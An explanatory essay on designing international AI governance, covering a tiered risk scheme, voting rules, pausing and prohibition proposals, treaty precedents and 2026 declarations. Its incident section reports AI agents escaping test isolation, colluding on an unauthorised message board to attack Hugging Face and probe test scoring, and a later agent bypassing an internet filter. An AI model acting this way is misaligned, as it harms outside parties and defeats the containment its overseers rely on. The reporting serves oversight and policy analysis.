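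A monopoly is necessary to confine a system to one developer and to let that developer study it without fear of being overtaken, but not for safety research, common tests, shared computing or the distribution of benefits. A government could achieve the first two aims by licensing a single company, but other countries would then have to trust that company and the government that controlled it. Rival states are unlikely to accept a monopoly held by another country, which is the strongest reason for making it international.

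## Who decides on tiers, and how a prohibition would work

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have a scientific commission estimate how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe. They would leave the limit on that risk to a political council, because scientists cannot calculate how much of it people should bear in return for new medicines or cheaper goods.

The UN's drug treaties have divided a similar decision this way for decades. Under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, the WHO assesses how harmful and how medically useful a drug is, and its findings on those points are final. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, then places the drug in one of four schedules, each with different restrictions. The Commission may also weigh economic, social and legal factors, so it can choose a looser schedule than the WHO recommends, but it has to defend that as a political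 choice.

An AI council could follow the same rule. If a government wanted to help a domestic company, it could not ask the council to lower the estimated risk of that company's model. It would have to argue openly for a higher limit, which would apply to every developer.

### Scientific advice without the power to restrict

Two international groups already advise governments on AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

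The other group is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives it 40 members, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. The panel publishes a yearly report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and presents it at a UN forum on AI. Its mandate excludes military AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) warned that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

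Neither group rates individual systems, and their reports don't trigger any restrictions. CIGI's commission would have to rate systems, and do so much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to complete each round of reports and its biodiversity panel takes three, partly because governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. Governments do not approve the AI panel's findings, and it published its first report four months after its first meeting. Developing countries wanted more government involvement in the panel, but richer countries opposed it.

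A commission also needs members who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the companies it would assess. Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Panel members must disclose conflicts of interest, but a commission that could shut down a product would need a stricter rule, such as letting company scientists give evidence but not vote on the rating.

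The UN panel's working method would also conflict with CIGI's precautionary rule. Panel co-chair Maria Ressa said the panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). In the earlier example of five research groups, such a panel would probably have left out the one-in-1,000 estimate, the only one that put the system in tier four. A commission could instead publish the whole range of estimates, with each group's reasons, and say which methods it considered sound.

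The council could still ignore this advice by never discussing it. To prevent that, the treaty could say that if the council doesn't respond to a new estimate within 30 days, the tier that follows from the estimate takes effect automatically.

### Voting in the council

The CIGI paper does not say how the council would vote. Many international bodies work by consensus, meaning a decision passes if no member formally objects. The UN General Assembly created the AI panel this way, without a vote. Governments find it easier to accept a decision they could have stopped, but they often reach consensus by removing whatever they disagree about. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution instead. A vague compromise would not work when the council has to decide whether a company may train a model.

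Consensus also becomes harder as membership grows. If each member had a 5% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a council of 20 would reach consensus about 36% of the time. A council of all 193 UN members would reach it about once in 20,000 attempts. Real governments bargain and follow their allies, so they would reach consensus more often, but bargaining takes time.

Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them alone. For AI, the choice of weights could determine the outcome of votes in advance. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to The National. If votes were weighted by computing power and decisions needed two thirds, the United States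 could make every decision alone, whereas weighting by population would give it about 4% of the votes.

A veto might persuade both countries to join, because neither could be outvoted. But each could then protect its own companies from restrictions, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can protect their allies from sanctions.

| Voting rule | Speed | Legitimacy | Main danger |
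|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Slow, especially with many members | High among governments | One member delays an urgent restriction |
| Weighted voting | Fast if the largest members agree | Depends on whether others accept the weights | Smaller countries bear risks they voted against |
| Vetoes for some members | Fast or impossible | Low among members without one | Leading AI countries exempt their own developers |

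The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combines some of these rules. Its members try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two thirds of them can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, provided they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. The new limits bind every member, including those that voted against them. In practice members have normally reached consensus, perhaps partly because holdouts knew they could be outvoted. An AI council could require separate majorities of countries with frontier developers and countries without them. But if only the United States and China were in the first group, each would again have a veto.

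### Moving a system between tiers

Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not set out the steps for changing a system's tier. This illustrative procedure uses all five of their bodies except the laboratory.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developer, inspector or government | Reports an incident, a test result or new evidence of safety |
| Provisional restriction | Agency | Stops the dangerous activity for up to 14 days, which the council can extend |
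| Review | Commission | Publishes new risk estimates within 60 days |
| Decision | Council | Confirms or changes the tier and gives reasons |
| Appeal | Adjudicator | Examines the evidence and procedure while the restriction stays in force |
| Release | Agency | Checks that the developer has met the conditions for a lower tier |

The drug treaties have several of these steps. Under the main treaty, from 1961, governments can put a new substance under provisional control before the WHO has finished assessing it. After the final decision, a country has 90 days to ask the UN Economic and Social Council to review it.

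A provisional restriction should stop as little as possible. If agents have escaped from a test, the agency could halt tests of that kind without making the company withdraw a product that customers use safely. Even so, a company earning $10 million a day from a suspended model would lose $140 million in two weeks. Having to compensate companies for false alarms might make the agency hesitate in a real emergency, but without any compensation, companies would have less protection against a careless order or a rival's malicious report. As a compromise, the agency could pay only when it had acted without reasonable evidence.

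The same procedure should let systems move to a lower tier. A developer could apply with evidence of a better safeguard, and the agency could have a third party test the safeguard before relaxing the rules. The council might also need fewer votes to tighten a restriction than to loosen one, since a wrongly delayed model can still be released later, though this reason fails if the council almost never loosens restrictions.

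### Two proposals for pausing

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which a model that exceeds a compute threshold must undergo audits during training, at intervals approved by government AI institutes. If the institutes then find that the model poses an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, member states must ensure that its development pauses.

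The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues say it must include the United States and China to be effective. Unlike CIGI, they would apply a prohibition to an international laboratory as well as to companies. They do not set a separate test for resuming, so the developer would presumably have to convince the institutes that the risk was no longer unacceptable.

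The proposal has no rule for resolving disagreements between the institutes. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so they would have to recognise one another's results. China would then depend on an American institute to stop an American company, and vice versa.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a faster scheme among developers in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the other developers, which pause related work. The developers analyse the capability, put safety precautions in place, and resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. The scheme could be voluntary, part of a contract between developers, run by a shared auditor, or required by law.

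If all developers paused together, the one that found a problem would lose less ground to its rivals than if it paused alone, so it would have less reason to hide the result. But false alarms would waste more time. Suppose five developers each ran four sets of tests a year, each set had a 2% chance of wrongly finding a danger, and a false alarm led to a six-week pause. Each developer would expect to lose about half a week a year if it paused only for its own alarms, and about two and a half weeks if all five paused together. Alaga and Schuett also warn that an agreement between competitors to stop work could violate antitrust law. The legal version would largely avoid that problem.

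Regulators and developers also have to decide who must prove what. Scholefield and colleagues report that Luca Righetti wants tests clear enough to convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil instead want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as in other high-risk industries. An ambiguous test result would let work continue under the first approach but stop it under the second.

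### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

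| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident publicly |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
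| 28 August | OpenAI starts the delayed run |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, on models that OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI gave the restart date in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI made every decision in the table except Hugging Face's disclosure, and no government or outside body had to approve the restart.

OpenAI (2026) also named the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser and said that the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files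 on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI had missed several signs in the preceding weeks that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Under the illustrative procedure, the first escape would have been a trigger. The agency could have suspended similar tests until OpenAI fixed its isolation controls, and it could have warned other developers to check theirs. This might have prevented the attack, but only if OpenAI had noticed the escape and reported it.

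If OpenAI had still missed the signs, the agency could have responded to Hugging Face's report by ordering every developer running cyber tests to search its logs that day. This might have shortened the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery. The agency would probably have helped little with containment, since OpenAI's engineers could shut down their own agents faster than an international official could.

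An international commission could have contributed more to the review by setting its own dates and staying longer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give their dates as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods end before OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, so neither covers its response or its decision to resume. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

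It is less clear which tier the commission would have chosen. The attack is not known to have killed anyone, and stricter testing rules might have been enough to keep the model in tier two. But the model had escaped its developer's control, and a cautious commission could have put it in tier three or four until someone explained why it escaped. OpenAI could have appealed, arguing that the failure was in its test environment, which it had since repaired.

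On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its added safeguards. A longer pause in August might not have prevented the September incident, but an outside reviewer could have required OpenAI to show that its containment worked before restarting.

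### Tier four and the proposed ban on superintelligence

A system could leave CIGI's tier four once its risk was "tolerable", which is the label for tier three. It would therefore normally go to the joint laboratory first, and companies could build it only after a second decision moved it to tier two.

Miotti, who founded ControlAI and helped write the MAGIC proposal, urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now, without waiting for "another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly outperforms people at most or all intellectual tasks. The ban would cover all such AI from the start, whereas CIGI's commission would first have to assess the risk of a proposed system.

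Such a ban need not be permanent. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and three colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while governments build institutions to manage it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. CIGI's tier four does not separately require public support, although its council would have to make decisions through a globally representative process.

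### Would a prohibition work?

**Defining the banned system.** Nobody can test whether a system is superintelligent before it exists, so a ban needs an earlier warning sign. Scholefield and colleagues report that Tolga Bilge's draft treaty uses compute as that sign and bans all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This limit is only slightly above the estimated training compute of GPT-4. *A Narrow Path* would also prohibit AI that improves other AI and AI that can break out of its environment. The rule against breaking out would have covered the models in the July incident, which nobody claimed were superintelligent. A ban based on warning signs is therefore easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, but it prohibits much more.

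The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by banning any toxic chemical intended as a weapon and having inspectors concentrate on a list of specific chemicals. An AI treaty could likewise ban superintelligence in general terms and have the commission keep a list of abilities and training methods that developers could not use without permission.

**Secret development.** A government could join the ban and cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded a large secret weapons programme. That treaty had no inspections. An AI treaty could include the checks on chips and data centres described earlier, though these are weak against small projects and stolen weights. Even an imperfect ban would make it much harder to raise hundreds of billions of dollars or recruit openly. It would do less to stop a rich government willing to fund the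 project itself, and if it restrained only honest countries, the least careful country could take the lead in AI development.

A ban on superintelligence could lead to deaths by delaying its benefits. Suppose superintelligence would save ten million lives a year, about one in six of all deaths, and a ban delayed it by ten years. About 100 million people would die whom superintelligence would have saved. If the ban was meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive, it would have to cut the chance of that catastrophe by more than 1.25 percentage points to save more lives, on average, than were lost to the delay. The ten million lives and the ten-year delay are invented figures, and the comparison leaves out future generations and benefits other than lives saved. It also assumes that only superintelligence could save those people. If less dangerous systems in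 the lower tiers could develop many of the same medicines, fewer people would die because of the ban. But if researchers learned nothing useful about safety during the ten years, the world would lose the benefits and still face the same danger afterwards.

The ban would be hard to lift because it is hard to prove that a system is safe without building it. Researchers could test control methods on weaker systems and predict how the methods would perform on slightly stronger ones. If the predictions were right, the council could allow the next step. This would not help much if dangerous behaviour appeared suddenly at a higher level of ability.

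Past restrictions have lasted for very different lengths of time. In July 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its risk. The US government issued detailed rules in 1976 and later relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than many had feared. Cannabis, by contrast, stayed in the strictest category of the 1961 drug treaty for almost 60 years. The WHO did not fully review it until 2018, and governments removed it from that category in December 2020 by 27 votes to 25.

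The biologists had set a date to meet again, while the drug treaty did not require the WHO to review cannabis regularly. A prohibition on AI could require the commission to report every year on whether the evidence had changed, and the council to vote on the result. The treaty would also need a rule for cases where the council cannot agree. One country with a veto could keep the ban in place indefinitely if the council had to vote to lift it, or end the ban if the council had to vote to renew it.

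## How states could be brought to join

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so if a country with frontier developers stays out of a tiered regime, the members pay for licences and inspections but still face the danger from that country's models. States could sign a framework convention first and add binding protocols later, as CIGI proposes. Alternatively, a few leading states could make a deal and invite others to join, or middle powers could start without the leaders and try to attract them or pressure them to join.

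### How the ozone treaties led to binding cuts

By the early 1980s, many scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In March 1985, governments agreed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemical. Two and a half years later they added the Montreal Protocol, under which industrialised countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members decided to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Every UN member now belongs to both treaties, and the world has stopped almost all production of CFCs.

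A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market and came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also stopped members from buying CFCs from countries outside it, so a producing country that stayed out would lose customers.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. China and India refused to join without financial help, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

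### Why the climate treaties stalled

Governments used the same method for climate change. In the 1992 framework convention, rich countries aimed to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000 but were not legally bound to. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave them binding targets, which averaged about 5% below 1990 levels for the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. Five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada ratified it but withdrew when it was on course to miss its target.

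Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, every country must submit a target and report on its progress, but each chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990.

AI resembles CFCs in having few producers, and fossil fuels in its value to the whole economy. Some protocols would therefore be easier to accept than others. Developers could protect model weights or report incidents at a modest cost, as refrigerator makers could switch chemicals. They would lose much more under a protocol that stopped them from building their most capable models, and they have no substitute to sell.

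A treaty also needs a rule for when it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so no small group had to make cuts alone. The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by countries responsible for 55% of the rich countries' 1990 emissions. The United States had 36%, and once it refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU agreed to support its entry into the WTO.

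The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power, so by staying out it could block an AI protocol that took effect only once countries with two thirds of that power had joined. A protocol that required only a certain number of states to join could start sooner, but the leading developers might be outside it.

Even the ozone negotiations were slow compared with progress in AI. The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989, 45 months after the Vienna Convention. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress, the compute needed to match a given model would fall about 50-fold in that time.

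### A framework convention for AI

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas compare a framework convention on AI with a series of single-issue treaties that have no continuing process for developing them. They complain that many people proposing new AI institutions rely on loose analogies with existing ones and neglect how to write the treaty.

Villalobos and Maas conclude that a framework convention may be the most tractable option, but warn that it could be ineffective, "like many framework conventions before it". The Vienna Convention set no limits of its own, and it worked because a strong protocol followed quickly. If no protocol follows, states are left with general promises. They therefore recommend a hybrid that covers AI broadly and also sets specific duties, and ways to implement them, on issues where states already agree.

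In late 2026, the most likely candidates for such duties were incident reporting and independent testing, because governments had endorsed both in several declarations. A hybrid convention could make them binding from the start and leave licences and the joint laboratory to later protocols. States would then get something useful even if later negotiations failed. But the convention could also lose members that would have accepted a vaguer text, and a government that had agreed to report incidents might use that as a reason to refuse anything more.

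### A deal among the leading states

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks in July 1963 to negotiate the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 other states signed within months. The three governments moved fast partly because they left out underground tests, where disagreement over inspections had held up earlier talks. All three could detect most of the banned tests from a distance.

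A US-China agreement on AI could start the same way, with very large training runs and other activities that are hard to hide. Few countries have frontier developers, so a deal between these two would immediately cover most of the systems that CIGI's upper tiers are meant to control.

The test ban also shows the limits of such deals. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all underground. France and China refused to sign and later tested in the atmosphere, China until 1980. Other states had no say in the terms. If the two leaders in AI made a similar deal, other states might suspect them of protecting their own companies from competition.

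### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers have written a major arms treaty without the leading military states. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to agree a ban on anti-personnel landmines within 14 months, and 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, although the United States greatly reduced its use of these mines.

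Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, because they felt threatened after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Middle powers could likewise abandon an AI agreement if they came to believe they needed a prohibited system for their defence.

A ban on landmines could achieve a good deal without the great powers, because each member that destroyed its mines made its own territory safer. But few middle powers have frontier AI developers to restrain, so they would mostly have to influence foreign companies, for example through the conditions on market access that LaForge and Orr propose.

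Before an EU summit on AI, Finland and Estonia called for investment in European frontier models as a foundation of Europe's influence over AI, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. They also wanted an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, and EU-wide measures for responding to serious incidents. Hungary had asked for a network of national contacts for cases where a developer loses control of a model. Testing and response teams would help in any coalition. European frontier models might bring more influence, but an international agreement would then have more developers to restrain.

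### What governments had agreed by December 2026

By December 2026, governments were using elements of all three routes, but had produced political declarations and proposals instead of treaties.

| Initiative | Who supports it | Legally binding? | Closest feature to the CIGI scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway-Finland call | 32 states and the European Commission | No | Capability thresholds and a possible international institution |
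| Paris Call for AI Security | 18 heads of state and government, and 11 AI leaders | No | Common framework for evaluating models |
| Guterres's risk management framework | Proposed by the UN Secretary-General | No | Common testing and independent oversight |
| White House accord | President Trump and six US companies | No | Outside auditors |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | No, as announced | Channel for reporting incidents |
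| Chinese proposals | China | No | Tiered management and a UN institution |

On 21 September, Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders from 20 states, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. By 20 November, leaders from 32 states had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

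The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA has its own inspectors, but the call does not specify who would do the checking or what states would do once they met.

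Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call sets no thresholds and does not itself create an agency. The United States, China and Britain were not among the first signatories. Norway plans to keep the subject under discussion by making frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)).

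French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants on 9 November, many of them by video. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first states to sign the Paris Call for AI Security, along with companies and civil society groups, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken*. Britain, Japan and the United States were not among these first signatories, although the British and Japanese leaders took part and the United States sent its treasury secretary.

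ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators, and have a way to shut the models down. Governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Together they would build a common evaluation framework and publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository.

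These promises are more specific than those in the Norway-Finland call, and developers made some of them. But the French presidency's statement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Under it, a developer that let evaluators in and then ignored their findings would apparently face no consequence.

At the Bridgetown summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked for a multilateral risk management framework within a year. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent oversight of advanced models. UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill had said beforehand that countries could use it to build their own safety systems, and that it was neither a treaty nor regulation.

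The organisers planned no negotiated outcome. The summit did issue a Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. Guterres said he would advise his successor to pay special attention to the control of AI (Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*).

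On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, under which each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. No other government signed it. An international agency could later accept the auditors' reports as evidence, but the accord is voluntary, and a company can leave it without breaking any law.

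**The US-China dialogue.** After a summit in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments have not announced any limit on what their developers may build. The incident channel could still be valuable if it works, because each government would learn whether the other reports incidents honestly before trusting it on anything more important.

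**China's proposals.** China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is the closest of the six to CIGI's language. It calls for testing based on risk levels, tiered management, and UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. It does not specify what each tier would require. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China on helping countries build AI capacity. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai.

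China also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. Belfield's alliance would be such a group, so China's support for a UN institution would not extend to every international laboratory.

As announced, none of the six initiatives would make a developer obtain an international licence or move its riskiest work to a joint laboratory. Some campaigners want governments to require licences. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, responded to the September speeches by demanding national licences before both development and release (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). He also wanted countries to exclude companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron similarly said that market access should depend on agreeing to the Paris principles.

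### The 18-day suspension

The June 2026 US directive gave other countries a practical reason to seek an agreement. It led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days from 12 June, though the company said the security problem officials raised did not justify the measure.

Five days after the shutdown began, G7 leaders discussed AI at a summit in France. Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if customers feared that Washington might switch off their services. He also said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge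 AI and Democracies to Cooperate* (2026) reports that the dispute added to existing European distrust of dependence on American technology.

An agreement could protect members from another sudden loss of access. For example, a government that suspended a model might have to give other members its reasons within 24 hours, restrict only the dangerous abilities if the developer could separate them from the rest, and submit the decision to a joint review within a week. The government could still act immediately in an emergency.

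The United States would give up some freedom of action in return for more dependable customers and, perhaps, guaranteed supplies from the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. Its promise would be hard to enforce in a serious crisis, because an American president would probably put national security first. Importing countries might therefore keep a second supplier even if they joined.

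Some importing countries want to be able to cut off access themselves. At Bridgetown, Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said her government should have a "kill switch" for foreign models in an emergency, and that this should be a condition of sale. A small country would find it easier to obtain such a switch through an agreement with many members than through its own contract with a large American company.

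### Access, votes and safety assistance

Member states could get earlier or cheaper access to frontier models, or time on shared computers. Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most widely used for AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power.

Access can also spread dangerous abilities. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used it to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. An AI agreement could reduce the danger by letting members use a model over a network without giving them its weights. The operators of a GPU pool could refuse large training runs. However, a country that could lose its access at any time would have less reason to give up developing its own models.

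One incentive to join is a vote. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion of AI. A seat on CIGI's council would give them some influence over risks that other countries create. The ozone fund set a useful precedent by giving developing countries half of the seats even though rich countries provided the money. A vote would be much less attractive to the United States, which can already influence frontier developers through its own laws. It would need another incentive, such as inspections in China.

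Safety assistance could give states a reason to join. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures cited by Gill. A member that suffered an AI-enabled attack could call on other members' experts. Countries would also need help to test foreign models in local languages, where safeguards can be weaker.

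Some of this help already exists. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-supported network for building AI skills has 27 centres in five regions. Guterres has also proposed a global fund. If every country can get this help without joining a treaty, it will give states little reason to join. But if the agency refused to help outsiders, a dangerous incident could spread from a country it had left unprepared. The agency could therefore share urgent warnings with everyone and reserve regular training and computing time for members.

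These benefits would appeal most to countries without frontier developers. A leading country would care more about its chance of winning the race, as in the simple joining model described earlier. It might join for a larger share of the benefits or for proof that its rivals were also holding back.

### The case for staying out

Even leaders who promote international rules do not want their own companies to fall behind. Macron and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten launched an initiative in which eight European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Siemens, promised to accelerate AI development. *Opt giganți industriali ai Europei își unesc forțele* reports the French presidency's estimate that their projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's economy between 2030 and 2035, and quotes Macron as saying that Europe can win the AI race. Most of these companies use AI in industry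 and do not build frontier models, so a regime confined to the riskiest systems might burden them little. The burden would fall mainly on the few countries whose companies build such models, which are also the countries whose participation in a treaty matters most.

**Sovereignty.** Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Some governments that favour cooperation also want to keep control of their own rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment after the Paris meeting but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Tier two could allow this if different methods met the same standard. Tiers three and four raise a much stronger objection because states could no longer decide for themselves whether to build certain systems.

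**Distrust.** At the G7 summit, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, urged democracies to produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable, a reference to China. A country that takes this view will hesitate to share a laboratory or accept equal limits. China has reason to distrust any regime whose members restrict its access to chips. Inspections would only partly ease this distrust, because they could miss small secret projects.

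**Doubt about the risks.** Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). More moderate sceptics can point out that experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could happen. Anews reports that AI researchers disagree about this in Norway, one of the two countries behind the September call. A government that waits may avoid years of restrictions on a technology that turns out to be controllable.

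Governments also lacked conclusive proof that CFCs were destroying ozone when they signed the Montreal Protocol. Two weeks later, scientists announced strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone over Antarctica, based on research flights into the ozone hole. The first cuts the protocol required were affordable, and members could tighten or relax them as the evidence changed. This precedent supports early duties to test models and report incidents more than it supports an early ban.

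Some critics who want strict rules doubt that a world agreement is the way to get them. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, says negotiations would take years while companies carried on as before (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. The EU could do part of this immediately, since it can already fine developers and order models off its market, but it would have far less power over a developer that sold nothing in Europe.
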